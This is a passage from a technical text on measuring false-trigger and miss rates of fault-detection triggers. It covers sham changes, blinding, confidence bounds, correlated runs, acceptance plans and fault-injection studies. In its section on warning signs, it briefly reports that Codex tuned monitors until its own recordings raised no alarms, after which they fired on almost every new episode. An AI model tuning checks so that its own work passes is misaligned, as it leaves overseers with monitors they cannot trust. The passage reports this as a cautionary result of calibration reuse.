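Even a repair that does no obvious damage changes what the test measures. Cao and colleagues had Codex run repair sessions on 40 Seaquest programs without changing the game. The average score rose 15%, but four programs' scores fell by more than 10%.

The researchers also replayed 61 ten-day deployments in which the game changed before the fourth day and the program then failed. Each deployment allowed one repair session. The programs' own checks triggered it before the change in 24 deployments, after the change in 15, and never in the other 22. When the researchers let early alarms pass without using up the session or altering the program, the checks raised an alarm after the change in 36 deployments. Both calculations used the same checks, so a live repair system had hidden much of their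 ability to detect the change.

Other automatic responses have to be off too. In one of the program formats that Cao and colleagues studied, a broken check also disabled the rules that relied on it, so a false alarm changed how the program played. An operator who sees an alarm may also affect the test by slowing the vehicle down or cleaning its hull, so nobody who runs the vehicle should see the log until the test is over. Only emergency stops stay on, and a run that ends in one stays in the record.

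Kurtoglu and colleagues used a similar arrangement in the 2010 competition's track on fault recovery. The evaluators scored the recovery actions that the programs recommended, but nobody carried out those actions during a scenario.

### Sham changes and blinding

To test whether the trigger detects a damaged propeller, a technician lifts the vehicle out of the water, swaps the propeller for a damaged one, restarts the computer and puts the vehicle back. An alarm afterwards may come from the damage, but it may also come from air trapped under the hull, a speed sensor that restarted with a different zero point, or the gap in the log. A *sham change* repeats all the handling but refits the original propeller.

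Suppose the trigger fires in 27 of 30 runs with the damaged propeller, in 9 of 30 after a sham change, and in 1 of 30 when nobody has touched the vehicle. The 27 alarms overstate how well the trigger detects the damage, because handling alone can set it off. If technicians also handle the vehicle this way in service, for example to change the battery, its owner will see these false triggers too. If the handling happens only in fault tests, the engineer should report the sham runs separately from the untouched ones.

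A simulation needs sham changes as well. The simplest is to write a setting's existing value back using the code that normally changes it, which shows whether writing alone triggers an alarm.

The test setup must not give the trigger clues about when or whether a change occurs, such as a file name, a run of unusual length or a restart that happens only before faults. The engineer can remove these clues by choosing the time of each change at random, giving all runs neutral names, and mixing altered, sham and untouched runs in random order. The untouched runs are essential, because if every run eventually contained a change, a trigger that always fired near the end would never be wrong. The people who review the alarms shouldn't know when changes occur either.

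### Reviewing every alarm

The review rule should state who inspects the vehicle, what they measure, how soon they do it, and how each finding counts. For the small vehicle, an inspector might repeat the bench test and measure the drag within a day of each alarm. The alarm is a false trigger if the vehicle passes or if nobody can find the cause. An alarm caused by a burst of sensor noise or the wake of a passing boat still counts as a false trigger, because both occur in normal service.

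*Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on monitoring computer networks, describes two ways to define a false positive and treats both as useful. In operation, people investigate an alarm and then decide whether it was false. In tests on recorded data, an alarm is false if it contradicts the labels fixed before the evaluation. A test on an unchanged machine starts with the label "unchanged", but investigating an alarm can show that the machine had changed.

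Inspecting only the runs with alarms can make the false-trigger rate look lower than it is. Suppose the trigger fires in 10 of 200 runs, and inspectors find weed on the propeller after 4 of the 10. If they reclassify those four as correct detections, the rate drops from 5% to 6 in 196, or 3%. But suppose they then check a random sample of the runs without alarms and find weed after 40% of those too. If weed counts as normal, the rate is 10 in 200. If it doesn't, only about 120 runs were on unchanged vehicles, and 6 of them had alarms. The rate is 5% either way, and it seemed to drop to 3% only because the inspectors hadn't yet checked the runs without alarms.

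Sometimes a supposedly healthy machine turns out to be faulty. Suppose 20 vehicles make 50 runs each and the trigger fires in 22 of the 1,000 runs. Twelve of the alarms come from one vehicle, and a bench test finds that it has a worn bearing. The engineer should keep the alarms in the log, record the evidence for the fault, and use something other than the trigger to estimate when the fault began. All of that vehicle's runs after that date, including those without alarms, then go in a separate row. If the bearing was worn from the start, the report should give two rates, 22 in 1,000 as planned and 10 in 950 without the faulty vehicle. If nobody can date the fault, the report should give the rates for the earliest and latest plausible dates. After repair, the vehicle can rejoin the test as a new machine.

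### Three evaluations with unaltered cases

In their study of robot skills, Qin and colleagues tested a detector that fires when the average reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three results. They added random noise of various strengths to the parameters of skills trained for a two-armed insertion task. One condition used zero noise, which works much like a sham change. They froze the final skills from four training runs and evaluated each set three times, with 30 episodes per evaluation. None of the 12 zero-noise evaluations set off the detector.

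This is encouraging, but the unaltered skills scored above the baseline, which made false triggers less likely. Their average scores over each training run were 0.5% to 10.3% above it, perhaps because the baseline came from earlier stages of training. For the set that scored 10.3% above it, the reward would have had to fall by about 23% to trigger the detector.

Qin and colleagues also warn that "clean" in their study means only that nobody injected noise. A separate gate, which compared newly trained skills with the current ones, rejected 22.5% of the clean candidates. That figure isn't a false-trigger rate on unchanged machines, because training had altered every candidate and may have made some worse.

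The diagnostic competitions included nominal runs of real hardware, in which nobody injected a fault. *Benchmarking Diagnostic Algorithms on an Electrical Power System Testbed*, by Kurtoglu, Narasimhan and colleagues, reports results from the ADAPT testbed. Developers received sample recordings, and the evaluators used a separate set for testing. Nominal runs made up 30 of the 62 test scenarios on a simplified version of the system and 40 of the 120 on the full system. The test software sent sensor values and commands to each algorithm but sent the fault data only to the program that recorded the results.

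The paper counts a false positive when an algorithm reports a fault in a nominal scenario, or before the fault is injected in a faulty one. Its formula divides the number of false positives by the total number of scenarios, but the printed rates for the simplified system are consistent with dividing by only the nominal scenarios plus the faulty ones with an early alarm. The printed results imply that an algorithm called HyDE-S had seven false positives, two in nominal scenarios and five before an injection. Its false positive rate is 11% by the formula and 20% in the printed results. The nominal scenarios alone correspond to a test on unchanged machines, and the rate on those is 7%.

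One nominal recording contained a brief spike from a current sensor, and seven of the nine algorithms reported a fault. Judging by the implied counts, this was the only false alarm on a nominal run for three of the seven. Other false alarms on the full system came from a relay whose sensor still showed the old position 51 milliseconds after the command to open. Both events were normal for the testbed. Another algorithm had a false-positive rate of 82%, which Kurtoglu and colleagues traced partly to an error in its rules but kept in the results.

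These scenarios lasted about four minutes each, so the 30 nominal ones add up to only two hours of healthy operation, and none ran long enough for a slow drift to develop. The loads also didn't vary. Kurtoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic test would have long healthy periods with occasional failures.

The third precedent comes from DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, a US defence research programme on AI systems that meet conditions absent from their training. In a SAIL-ON trial, a system first works under familiar conditions, and then the evaluators introduce a novelty. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* defines the percentage of false positive trials as the share of trials in which the system declares a change before the novelty appears. A separate measure covers detections after it appears.

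The familiar part of such a trial works as a test on an unchanged machine, but the result depends on how long that part lasts. If a system has a 1% chance of a false declaration in each independent batch of data, about 10% of trials will have one within 10 batches and 39% within 50. The programme's software also calculates accuracy, precision and recall for the period before the novelty, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Metric API*. Nothing in that period is novel, so recall is undefined and precision is zero whenever the system declares any novelty. Accuracy is the useful measure because it equals one minus the false-trigger rate per sample.

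DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)* describes two settings for an image and video task. In one, the system must detect the novelty itself, and in the other, called "with red light", the evaluators provide the detection. The second setting can show how well a system adapts, but only the first can measure false triggers.

### Signs that the test has gone wrong

When a test reuses calibration runs, the false-trigger rate is usually very low and then rises on fresh data. In an extreme case, Codex adjusted monitors until its own recordings raised no alarms, and the monitors then fired on nearly every new episode. Overlapping dates or file names in the calibration and test sets are a more direct sign of reuse. NASA's *DXC'09 Industrial Track Competition Data* explains that after the first ADAPT competition, the organisers held a rematch using both the original data and new recordings.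 Only the new recordings were a fair test for anyone who had already studied the original data. According to *DXC'11 Industrial Track Competition Data*, nobody entered one track of the third competition, so NASA kept that track's data for a future contest.

Testing only one machine can miss the problem. In the online service that Cao and colleagues studied, the programs' own checks fired on 17% of unchanged episodes on average. Almost all of these false alarms came from 5 of the 18 programs, each with a check that fired in 30% to 90% of episodes. An engineer who tested one program at random would have had a 72% chance of picking one of the other 13 and concluding that false alarms were rare. Results for each serial number would reveal such a pattern if the test included enough machines.

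Tests run only in ideal weather miss some of the conditions recorded in the service log. If the vehicle works in water from 4 to 24 °C and every test took place between 15 and 18 °C, the results provide little evidence about false triggers in winter. Cancelled runs are another sign of this problem, because crews tend to postpone tests on the rough days when false triggers are most likely. The test log should therefore include every planned run that didn't take place, with the reason.

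When somebody changes a threshold after seeing the result, the new threshold often sits just above the highest score in the test, or the settings file is newer than the first test run. Cao and colleagues openly made such a change to reach the 4% rate for the Seaquest checks with learned ranges, because their planned setting fired on 28% of unchanged episodes. Only fresh programs could then show whether the low rate held up. It did on the other Codex programs, where the new setting fired on 5% of unchanged episodes in Seaquest, 2% in Kangaroo and none in the online service.

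Zero false triggers may also mean that the trigger never ran. Qin and colleagues described a safety layer that checked every action of their robots, then discovered from the code that it had not been active in any training run. Logging the trigger's score every second, as well as its alarms, would reveal this, because a working trigger's score varies even on a healthy machine.

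## Calculating the false-trigger rate and its uncertainty

A boat passes the small vehicle during a 600-second run. The score is beyond the threshold from second 100 through second 139, drops back for two seconds, and is beyond it again from second 142 through second 160. It is beyond the threshold once more from second 400 through second 405. Counting seconds gives 65 false triggers for this run, counting unbroken stretches gives three, and counting runs gives one.

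An alarm that stays on counts as one false trigger, however long it lasts. A *reset rule* defines when the alarm ends, for example after 60 consecutive seconds below the threshold. Under that rule, the two early stretches count as one false trigger, and the run has two in total. The rule should match what happens in service. If an alarm in service stays on until a technician clears it, everything after the first crossing belongs to the same alarm. The operating hours should exclude time during which the trigger can't fire again.

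The unit of the false-trigger rate should match how the owner incurs costs. A rate per run (runs with at least one false trigger, divided by all runs) suits a vehicle that makes separate trips, and a rate per hour suits a pump that runs continuously. A rate per machine (the share of machines with at least one false trigger in a stated period) suits an owner who recalls a vehicle after any alarm, but it has the smallest denominator, which can leave the rate very uncertain. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, gives the example of an airline that inspects five aircraft and finds no corrosion. With 95% confidence, that shows only that fewer than about 45% of such aircraft have corrosion.

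### From a count to an upper bound

The observed rate is the number of runs with a false trigger, $k$, divided by the number of runs, $n$. The upper bound is the rate at which a count of $k$ or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. It is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. If runs are independent and have the same true false-trigger rate, the upper bound falls below that rate in at most 5% of tests.

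With no false triggers the equation shrinks to $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For 60 quiet runs,

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

If n runs produce no false triggers, the 95% upper bound on the false-trigger rate is approximately $3/n$, known as the "rule of three". An engineer needs 299 runs without a false trigger to bring the bound down to 1%. Two false triggers in 200 runs give a bound of about 3.1%, because at that rate the chances of seeing zero, one or two are roughly 0.2%, 1.2% and 3.7%, which add up to about 5%.

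Two common shortcuts give upper bounds that are too low. One is the textbook formula, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. It gives a bound of 2.2% for two false triggers in 200 runs, and zero when there are no false triggers. The other is to assume that the next run will produce a false trigger, so 60 runs without one give a bound of 1 in 61, or 1.6%. Scholz shows that this bound has only about 63% confidence.

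Many software packages print two-sided intervals, which can cause the opposite confusion. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives a two-sided 90% interval of 7% to 40% for 4 defects in 20 items. The upper end is a one-sided 95% bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound, which for 60 quiet runs is 6.0%.

### Operating hours

For a rate per hour, the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. The engineer finds the expected count $\mu$ that solves

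$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^i}{i!} = 0.05$$

and divides it by the hours of operation. For zero, one, two and three false triggers, $\mu$ is 3.00, 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. Two false triggers in 100 hours therefore give a bound of 0.063 per hour, or one every 16 hours, although the observed rate is one every 50.

The fleet from "Setting the threshold" had a limit of 12 false triggers a year over 50,000 ten-minute runs, which is 0.00144 per hour. Showing that the fleet meets this limit requires about 2,080 hours without a false trigger. All 20 vehicles together would need about 62 working days, and one false trigger in that time would raise the requirement to nearly 3,300 hours.

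These calculations assume that false triggers occur independently and at a steady rate. This assumption is wrong if most of them come on choppy days or from one vehicle.

### Runs of the same machine

Suppose one vehicle in four has a slightly noisy thruster, still within the limits for an unchanged machine, that causes a false trigger in a quarter of its runs. The other vehicles never have false triggers, so the fleet's overall rate is 6.25%. An engineer picks ten vehicles at random and runs each 20 times. If the 200 runs were independent, the chance of seeing no false triggers would be about 1 in 400,000. The actual chance is about 6%, because that only requires all ten vehicles to have quiet thrusters. With no false triggers in 200 runs, the binomial upper bound on the rate is 1.5%, less than a quarter of the true rate.

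The usual correction uses the within-vehicle correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if two runs of the same vehicle are no more alike than runs of different vehicles, and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ runs per vehicle, the *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

In the example $\rho$ is exactly 0.2, so 200 runs give about as much information as $200/4.8 \approx 42$ independent runs. Zero false triggers in 42 independent runs gives a bound of about 7%. This is approximate because the formula matches only the variance of the count, but it is far more accurate than 1.5%.

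More runs of the same ten vehicles barely help, because at $\rho = 0.2$ their effective sample size can never exceed 50, however long the test lasts. A 1% bound would need at least 60 vehicles. The same formula applies to days in place of vehicles, since runs on one warm day also resemble each other.

*National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) applies the same idea to American health surveys, where people from one district resemble each other. It divides the sample size by a "design effect" estimated from the data and puts the result into the Clopper-Pearson formula. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* makes the same substitution but also adjusts for the degrees of freedom, which matters when there are few groups.

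The estimate isn't possible when nothing has fired. With zero events, every vehicle has the same result and the estimated variance is zero, so the data contain no information about $\rho$. Parker and colleagues go back to the plain sample size in that case and send the estimate to a reviewer. For a trigger this would restore the 1.5%, which is the wrong direction to err in. It is better to assume a correlation, say where it came from, and show what other values would do:

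| Assumed correlation | Effective runs (of 200) | Upper bound with no false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 103 | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4.2% |
| 0.2 | 42 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

An earlier trigger that fired on the same vehicles can supply a value, as can the highest score in each run, which varies even when no run crosses the threshold. The highest scores are only a rough guide, because a vehicle may look ordinary on most runs and differ from other vehicles only in its most extreme ones.

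When several machines have had false triggers, the engineer can resample by machine, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For a test of 20 vehicles, a computer draws 20 vehicles at random, allowing the same one to be drawn more than once, and keeps all the runs of each vehicle it draws. It calculates the false-trigger rate from those runs, repeats the process about 10,000 times, and takes the rate that 95% of the results don't exceed.

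In the earlier test, 22 of 1,000 runs had alarms, and 12 of those came from one vehicle. If the bench test had found nothing wrong with that vehicle, and the other ten alarms had each come from a different vehicle, the binomial bound would be 3.1% and resampling vehicles would give about 4.5%. Even 4.5% is probably too low, because more than a third of the resamples leave out the noisy vehicle and none can include a vehicle noisier than the worst one tested. Estimating $\rho$ from the same data and using the effective sample size gives just over 5%, which is the safer figure to report when alarms are this concentrated. Resampling is useless when there are no alarms, because every resample gives zero.

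### A prediction checked against flight data

Quiet runs are expensive, so an evaluator may prefer to calculate the false-trigger rate from a model of the noise and use test data only to check the model. Hu and Seiler tried this in *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System* with a 1.9 kg fixed-wing drone. Their detector applied a fixed threshold to the residuals for roll rate and yaw rate.

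Their prediction has to allow for correlation between readings. Let $Q(1)$ be the probability that one residual stays inside the threshold, and $Q(2)$ the probability that two in a row do. If each later reading has the same chance of staying inside, given that the one before it did, the probability of a false alarm in $N$ readings is

$$1 - Q(2)\left[\frac{Q(2)}{Q(1)}\right]^{N-2}$$

For the small vehicle, with $Q(1) = 0.999$ and $Q(2) = 0.9985$, this gives a 26% chance of at least one false trigger in a 600-second run, compared with 45% if the seconds were independent. Hu and Seiler computed $Q(1)$ and $Q(2)$ from a noise model with Gaussian shocks, fitted to data from one flight.

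They had six flights without faults, each 20 seconds long and recorded 50 times a second. They estimated that checking an hourly (180,000-reading) false-alarm probability of about 1% would take at least 1,000 one-hour flights, but their aircraft could fly for at most 20 minutes. So they checked the prediction over five readings, a tenth of a second. The five flights not used for fitting gave 1,000 groups of five readings. They used every other group to reduce correlation, which left 500.

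At low thresholds, the false-alarm rate in the flight data stayed within the prediction. At higher thresholds, above 0.5 radians per second for roll, false alarms were more common than predicted because large residuals occurred more often than a Gaussian distribution allows. The yaw residuals were closer to Gaussian, and their false-alarm rate was closer to the prediction. Hu and Seiler suspect that sharp banking manoeuvres caused the excess false alarms by making the noise stronger at some moments than at others, but they had no gentler flights to test this.

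The disagreement matters because it occurs at high thresholds, which a designer who wants few false alarms will choose. There were also too few data to settle much at those thresholds. Even if 500 independent groups produced no alarms, the true rate could still be 0.6% per tenth of a second, or over 200 false alarms an hour. The groups also weren't independent, since under the paper's noise model for yaw, the last reading of one group and the first reading of the next group used have a correlation of about 0.8.

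According to a note added to the paper, the proof that the formula above is an upper bound has a flaw. The bound holds under an extra condition on how the readings depend on each other, but nobody has shown that these noise models meet it. The note also correctly states that checking a prediction over short windows doesn't depend on that theorem, but agreement over a tenth of a second is weak evidence that the prediction holds over an hour.

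### Rates too low to test

Some limits are too low for any test to verify. Scholz mentions commercial aviation's requirement of at most one bad event in a billion departures. To support a claim that they meet it, engineers multiply the larger, verifiable risks of redundant parts.

*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, does something similar for NASA's Space Launch System. An abort trigger on this rocket recommends that the crew escape, so a false one wastes the mission. The worked example, which uses partly fictitious data, is a trigger for low pressure in a propellant tank. Four sensors feed two sets of electronics and three flight computers. Each computer averages the four readings and recommends an abort if the average stays below 25 pounds per square inch (psi). Normal pressure is 40 psi.

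The method has five steps:

1. Draw every component between the sensors and the decision.
2. Work out which failures could cause a false abort or hide a real emergency. One sensor failing to zero lowers the average from 40 to 30, which is harmless, but two lower it to 20.
3. Bound each component's failure probability. A failure that might push the reading either way counts in full towards false aborts and again in full towards misses.
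4. Combine the components in a *fault tree*, a diagram of which combinations of failures produce the bad outcome, including failures of several parts from a shared cause.
5. Repeat the calculation with software that discards implausible sensor readings, and compare.

For a ten-minute mission, the total calculated probability was $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for a false abort and $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for missing an emergency that has occurred. Discarding implausible readings cut each by about a tenth. Supporting the false-abort figure by testing would take about 5.3 million flights without a false abort. The method instead uses assumed failure rates for each part and assumed fractions of failures that share a cause. All the largest contributions to the totals came from shared causes, and the fractions are cited to a report on nuclear power plants.

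The totals are upper bounds only if the fault tree is right, and here it doesn't match the rest of the example. It treats the sensors as failed only when three or more fail together, although two are enough for a false abort, according to step 2. By the paper's formula, the missing pairs would add about $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The tree understates misses by much more. If the true pressure is 20 psi and one sensor sticks at its maximum of 60, the average is 30 and no alarm sounds. The probability that any of the four sensors sticks this way is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, more than 50 times the printed total.

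The false positives in this calculation also come from broken sensors and computers. Normal variation doesn't cause any, because the healthy average is about 20 standard deviations above the threshold. The small vehicle's threshold is only a few standard deviations from its healthy scores, so normal variation can cause false triggers. Its owner could use a fault tree to add the risk from broken parts, but would still need the unchanged runs to measure the false triggers from normal variation.

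### The acceptance rule

A trigger passes if the upper bound on its false-trigger rate is below the limit. Two false triggers in 200 runs is an observed rate of 1%, but the upper bound is 3.1%, so the trigger fails a 2% limit. This failure means the test hasn't shown that the trigger meets the limit. The trigger may still meet it, since the same data are compatible with a true rate of 0.2%.

Before the first run, the engineer writes down the limit on the false-trigger rate, the confidence level, the number of runs and the largest number of false triggers that will pass. The table gives four such plans for a 1% limit at 95% confidence, assuming independent runs.

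| False triggers allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

A trigger whose true rate is a tenth of the permitted limit still fails the shortest plan one time in four. An engineer who can complete a longer plan should use one, and should aim for a true rate well below the limit, because a trigger at half the limit fails each of the four plans more than half the time. If runs of the same vehicle are correlated, the effective number of runs has to reach the figure in the table.

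### Retuning and stopping early

After a failed test, an engineer will usually change the trigger and retest it on the same runs. Suppose the engineer tries 20 variants on the same 60 runs, and each has a true false-trigger rate of 5%. A given variant has a 4.6% chance of showing no false triggers. If the variants fire independently of each other, the chance that at least one shows none is 61%. The engineer would then report an upper bound of 4.9% for a trigger whose true rate is 5%. The bound accounts for luck in testing one trigger chosen beforehand, and picking the best of 20 afterward makes a misleading result much more likely.

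Raising a single threshold by a rule fixed in advance is less harmful, because the ranking argument from "Setting the threshold" applies, but the new version still needs fresh test runs.

Even with fresh runs for each attempt, repeated attempts raise the chance that a trigger passes by luck. A trigger whose true rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, and up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. An owner who allows five attempts can require 99% confidence in each, which raises the shortest plan for a 1% limit from 299 runs to 459. The report should also list the failed attempts.

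Stopping when the count looks good causes the same problem within a single test. Suppose the limit is 5%, the true rate is exactly 5%, and the engineer recalculates the bound after every run and stops once it falls below the limit. That happens at run 59 with no false triggers, at run 93 with one, at run 124 with two, and so on. The chance of passing by run 181 is about 12%, not 5%. With no cap on the number of runs, the system would be certain to pass eventually.

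A test can use a stopping rule if the calculation accounts for it. Scholz derives the upper bound for a test that ends at a chosen number of events. If the plan was to stop at the third false trigger, and that trigger comes on run 200, the upper bound on the false-trigger rate is 3.1%. Three false triggers in a test fixed at 200 runs would give 3.8%.

An engineer who wants to check the results after every run can use an anytime-valid test instead. For a 1% limit, the test keeps a score that starts at 1. The score is multiplied by $0.998/0.99$ after each quiet run (one without a false trigger) and divided by 5 after each run with a false trigger. The trigger passes if the score reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the true rate is 1% or more. Passing takes 373 quiet runs, plus about 200 more for each run with a false trigger.

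## Checking that the trigger still catches faults

A trigger that never fires would pass every acceptance plan in the previous section, and careful engineers can build one by accident. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors of sensor faults on a simulated four-legged robot. One detector never fired in any of the 640 episodes with a faulty sensor. It counted readings that were unusual for that point in the robot's stride. Its threshold was the largest share of unusual readings in any one second of the fault-free calibration episodes, which seems a sensible way to avoid false triggers.

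### Misses and delay

The *miss rate* is the share of failures that the trigger misses, and the *detection rate* is the share it catches. Both need a deadline, after which a signal counts as a miss. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the fault to the first signal after it.

Average delays can mislead because they leave out missed faults. Suppose one trigger catches five of ten faults in 2 seconds each and misses the rest. A second trigger catches the same five in 2 seconds each and the other five in 60. The average delay is 2 seconds for the first trigger and 31 for the second, although the second is never slower and misses nothing. The share of faults caught within several deadlines is a better measure, such as 50% within 10 seconds and 100% within 60 for the second trigger.

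Some detections happen by chance. A trigger that fires falsely in 5% of healthy runs will also fire in about 5% of runs with a fault it cannot detect, so a 5% detection rate would not show that it can detect the fault. An alarm that starts before the fault counts as a false trigger, even if it is still on when the fault begins.

### Comparing triggers at the same limit

Lowering a threshold catches more faults but also causes more false triggers, so two triggers should be compared at the same false-trigger rate. Many studies instead report the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-trigger rate for every possible threshold. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty record scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

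This area can be larger for the worse trigger. Suppose trigger A scores 70% of faulty runs above every healthy run, but scores the other 30% no differently from healthy runs. Its area is 0.85. Trigger B scores every faulty run above 95% of healthy runs, but below the other 5%, which took place in choppy water. Its area is 0.95. If the owner allows false triggers in 1% of healthy runs, A catches 70% of faults and B catches none. B has the larger area because it catches more faults at thresholds that produce too many false triggers for this owner.

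At NASA, Martin (2009, in *Aerospace Technologies Advancements*) compared three anomaly detectors on data from the last minute before seven Space Shuttle launches, with simulated leaks added. Their areas under the ROC curve were 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first two detected about 79% of the faulty readings, while the third detected 11%.

Martin proposed measuring the area only up to a maximum false-positive rate, a method that radiologists already used, although the chapter's own results use the full area. Dividing the limited area by the limit gives an average detection rate over the thresholds the owner would accept:

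$$\frac{1}{f}\int_0^{f} D(x)\,dx$$

Here $f$ is the limit and $D(x)$ is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of $x$. With a 1% limit, trigger A scores about 0.70 and trigger B scores zero. An owner who has chosen one limit can use the detection rate at that limit.

The limit still needs a sensible unit. Martin's rates count single readings, so at 25 readings a second, a 1% limit allows 15 false positives in the final minute. The limit also needs enough healthy runs to test it. With 60 runs, the observed false-trigger rate moves in steps of 1.7 percentage points, so a detection rate "at 1%" is the rate when none of those runs has a false trigger.

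### Choosing and injecting faults

Real faults are too rare to provide enough test cases, so engineers create them. They can choose which faults to create from a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and how serious each failure would be. Martin took two leaks from such a list and simulated them as straight-line drops in the recorded values. In one, the fuel pressure started falling 28 seconds before launch and levelled off 13 seconds later. In the other, the hydraulic fluid level fell within one second.

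A test that uses only severe faults makes most triggers look alike. Three of the rules compared in "Setting the threshold" detected a 27% loss of thrust equally fast, but at a 7% loss the slowest took about 100 times as long as the fastest. The test should therefore include faults near the smallest size that affects the task, with a separate result for each size.

Some triggers respond more slowly after a long healthy period, so test faults should begin at random times, including late in a run. Some of these faults should develop gradually, as wear does.

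Injecting a fault in software takes little effort, but an edited recording leaves out the machine's response to the fault. If an engineer edits a recording made at $u = 0.6$ to show the speeds that a thruster with a 27% loss would have produced, the speed settles at 0.88 instead of 1.20, and the score is about −4. On a real vehicle, a speed controller would raise the command to about 0.82 to hold the speed at 1.20, and the score would be about −5.5. A trigger that used speed alone would easily catch the fault in the edited recording but miss it on the real vehicle. A full simulation with the controller active avoids this problem if the simulation is accurate. Injecting the fault on hardware gives the true response, but engineers usually inject only faults they can undo.

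Faults chosen by the trigger's author tend to make it look better than it is, because the author knows which quantities it measures and may drop faults it seems to miss. Ziegler and colleagues chose 10 of their 37 faults partly by how well an early version of their method handled them, and they report the results for those 10 separately. When they repaired sensor readings using the method's diagnoses, successful walking rose by 44 percentage points on those 10 faults and by 12 on the others. Part of that gap may exist because the 10 faults did more harm to begin with, which left more room for improvement. It is safer to take faults from maintenance records or from somebody who hasn't seen the trigger, as Cao and colleagues did with isolated Codex sessions.

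### An actuator tested in the water

*Design and In-Water Testing of a Fault-Detection System* (Kemp, Erickson and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a detector on an underwater vehicle that tilts itself by sliding its battery back and forth. Most failures of this mechanism happen when the motor drives the battery past its travel limit and overloads. The team injected this fault by commanding the battery past the limit, stopping just short of damage. They left out the other known failure, in which the motor loses its connection to the battery, because a reversible version would have required major changes to the vehicle.

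The detector compared the motor current with the current expected at the vehicle's tilt, and it fired when the difference exceeded a threshold a set number of times in a row. It raised no false alarms in 495 healthy runs at thresholds above 30 milliamps. It caught every fault in 30 runs with faults. At a threshold of 30 milliamps, it fired within 3 seconds. The mechanism fails about 10 seconds after first touching its limit, which leaves about 7 seconds to stop it.

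These are good results for a large, fast-growing fault. But the team chose the 30-milliamp threshold using the same 495 runs, so the zero false alarms are a calibration result. With no misses in 30 faults, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still 9.5%, even if the runs were independent. The healthy runs also stayed well away from the travel limit, while every faulty run began within a millimetre of it. Healthy moves that ended just short of the limit would have shown whether being near it could set off the detector.

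The false alarms at lower thresholds happened because the software used data up to a quarter of a second old. It ignored the first half-second of each move, when the current surges, but because of the delay it sometimes read part of the surge after that half-second had passed.

### Eleven detectors at three false alarms a day

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at a false-positive rate fixed before any results were available. A detector that checks a plant every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day.

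The disturbances imitate cyber attacks. Blakely inserted them into recordings from a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, and scaled each one to the channels it altered. The table covers the seven disturbances used on both systems, at the second of four severities. At that level the readings often leave their usual range but stay within each channel's limits, so a simple limit alarm would miss them. Each cell gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in the family flagged.

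| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small setpoint changes, like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related channels shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Sensors losing precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
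| Old readings replayed as new | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drifting sensor with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The neural detectors caught far less on the plant than on the simulated process, and even the classical statistical methods went from catching all of the oscillating flow to almost none. The detectors' ranking carried over somewhat better, with about 22% of detector pairs swapping places between the two processes at this limit. A simulator can therefore give some guidance on which detector to choose, but it can't predict the detection rate in service. The two processes differ in many ways besides one being simulated, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop comes from simulation.

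Each kind of fault needs its own row because a detector can catch some kinds and miss others. One classical detector, which scores how quickly the readings change, separated four kinds of disturbance from normal data perfectly. But when Blakely shifted readings on the plant by a constant amount, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.500, the same as chance, because a constant shift leaves the differences between successive readings unchanged. When sensors stuck at one value, the area was about 0.44, worse than chance, because a stuck sensor is steadier than a healthy one. A detector that compared levels caught the stuck sensors easily.

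The rates are percentages of readings, not of disturbances. A rate of 6% could mean that the detector flagged 6% of the readings in every disturbance, which an operator would probably notice, or that it flagged every reading in 6% of disturbances and none in the rest. The study doesn't report detection delays, which would have helped distinguish these cases. Blakely also set the thresholds using the detectors' training data, so the real number of false alarms could be higher than three a day.

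### Sensor faults in a walking robot

The second detector Ziegler and colleagues tested, their own, did fire. It uses a simple model of the robot's control program. The model predicts each joint command as a regular stride plus a correction from each sensor. The detector flags a joint when its correction is more than two standard deviations from the healthy average at that point in the stride. Every second, it calculates the share of joint readings that are flagged. From the fifth second on, it fires if the lower quartile of these shares, the value that three-quarters of them exceed, is above a threshold set using healthy episodes.

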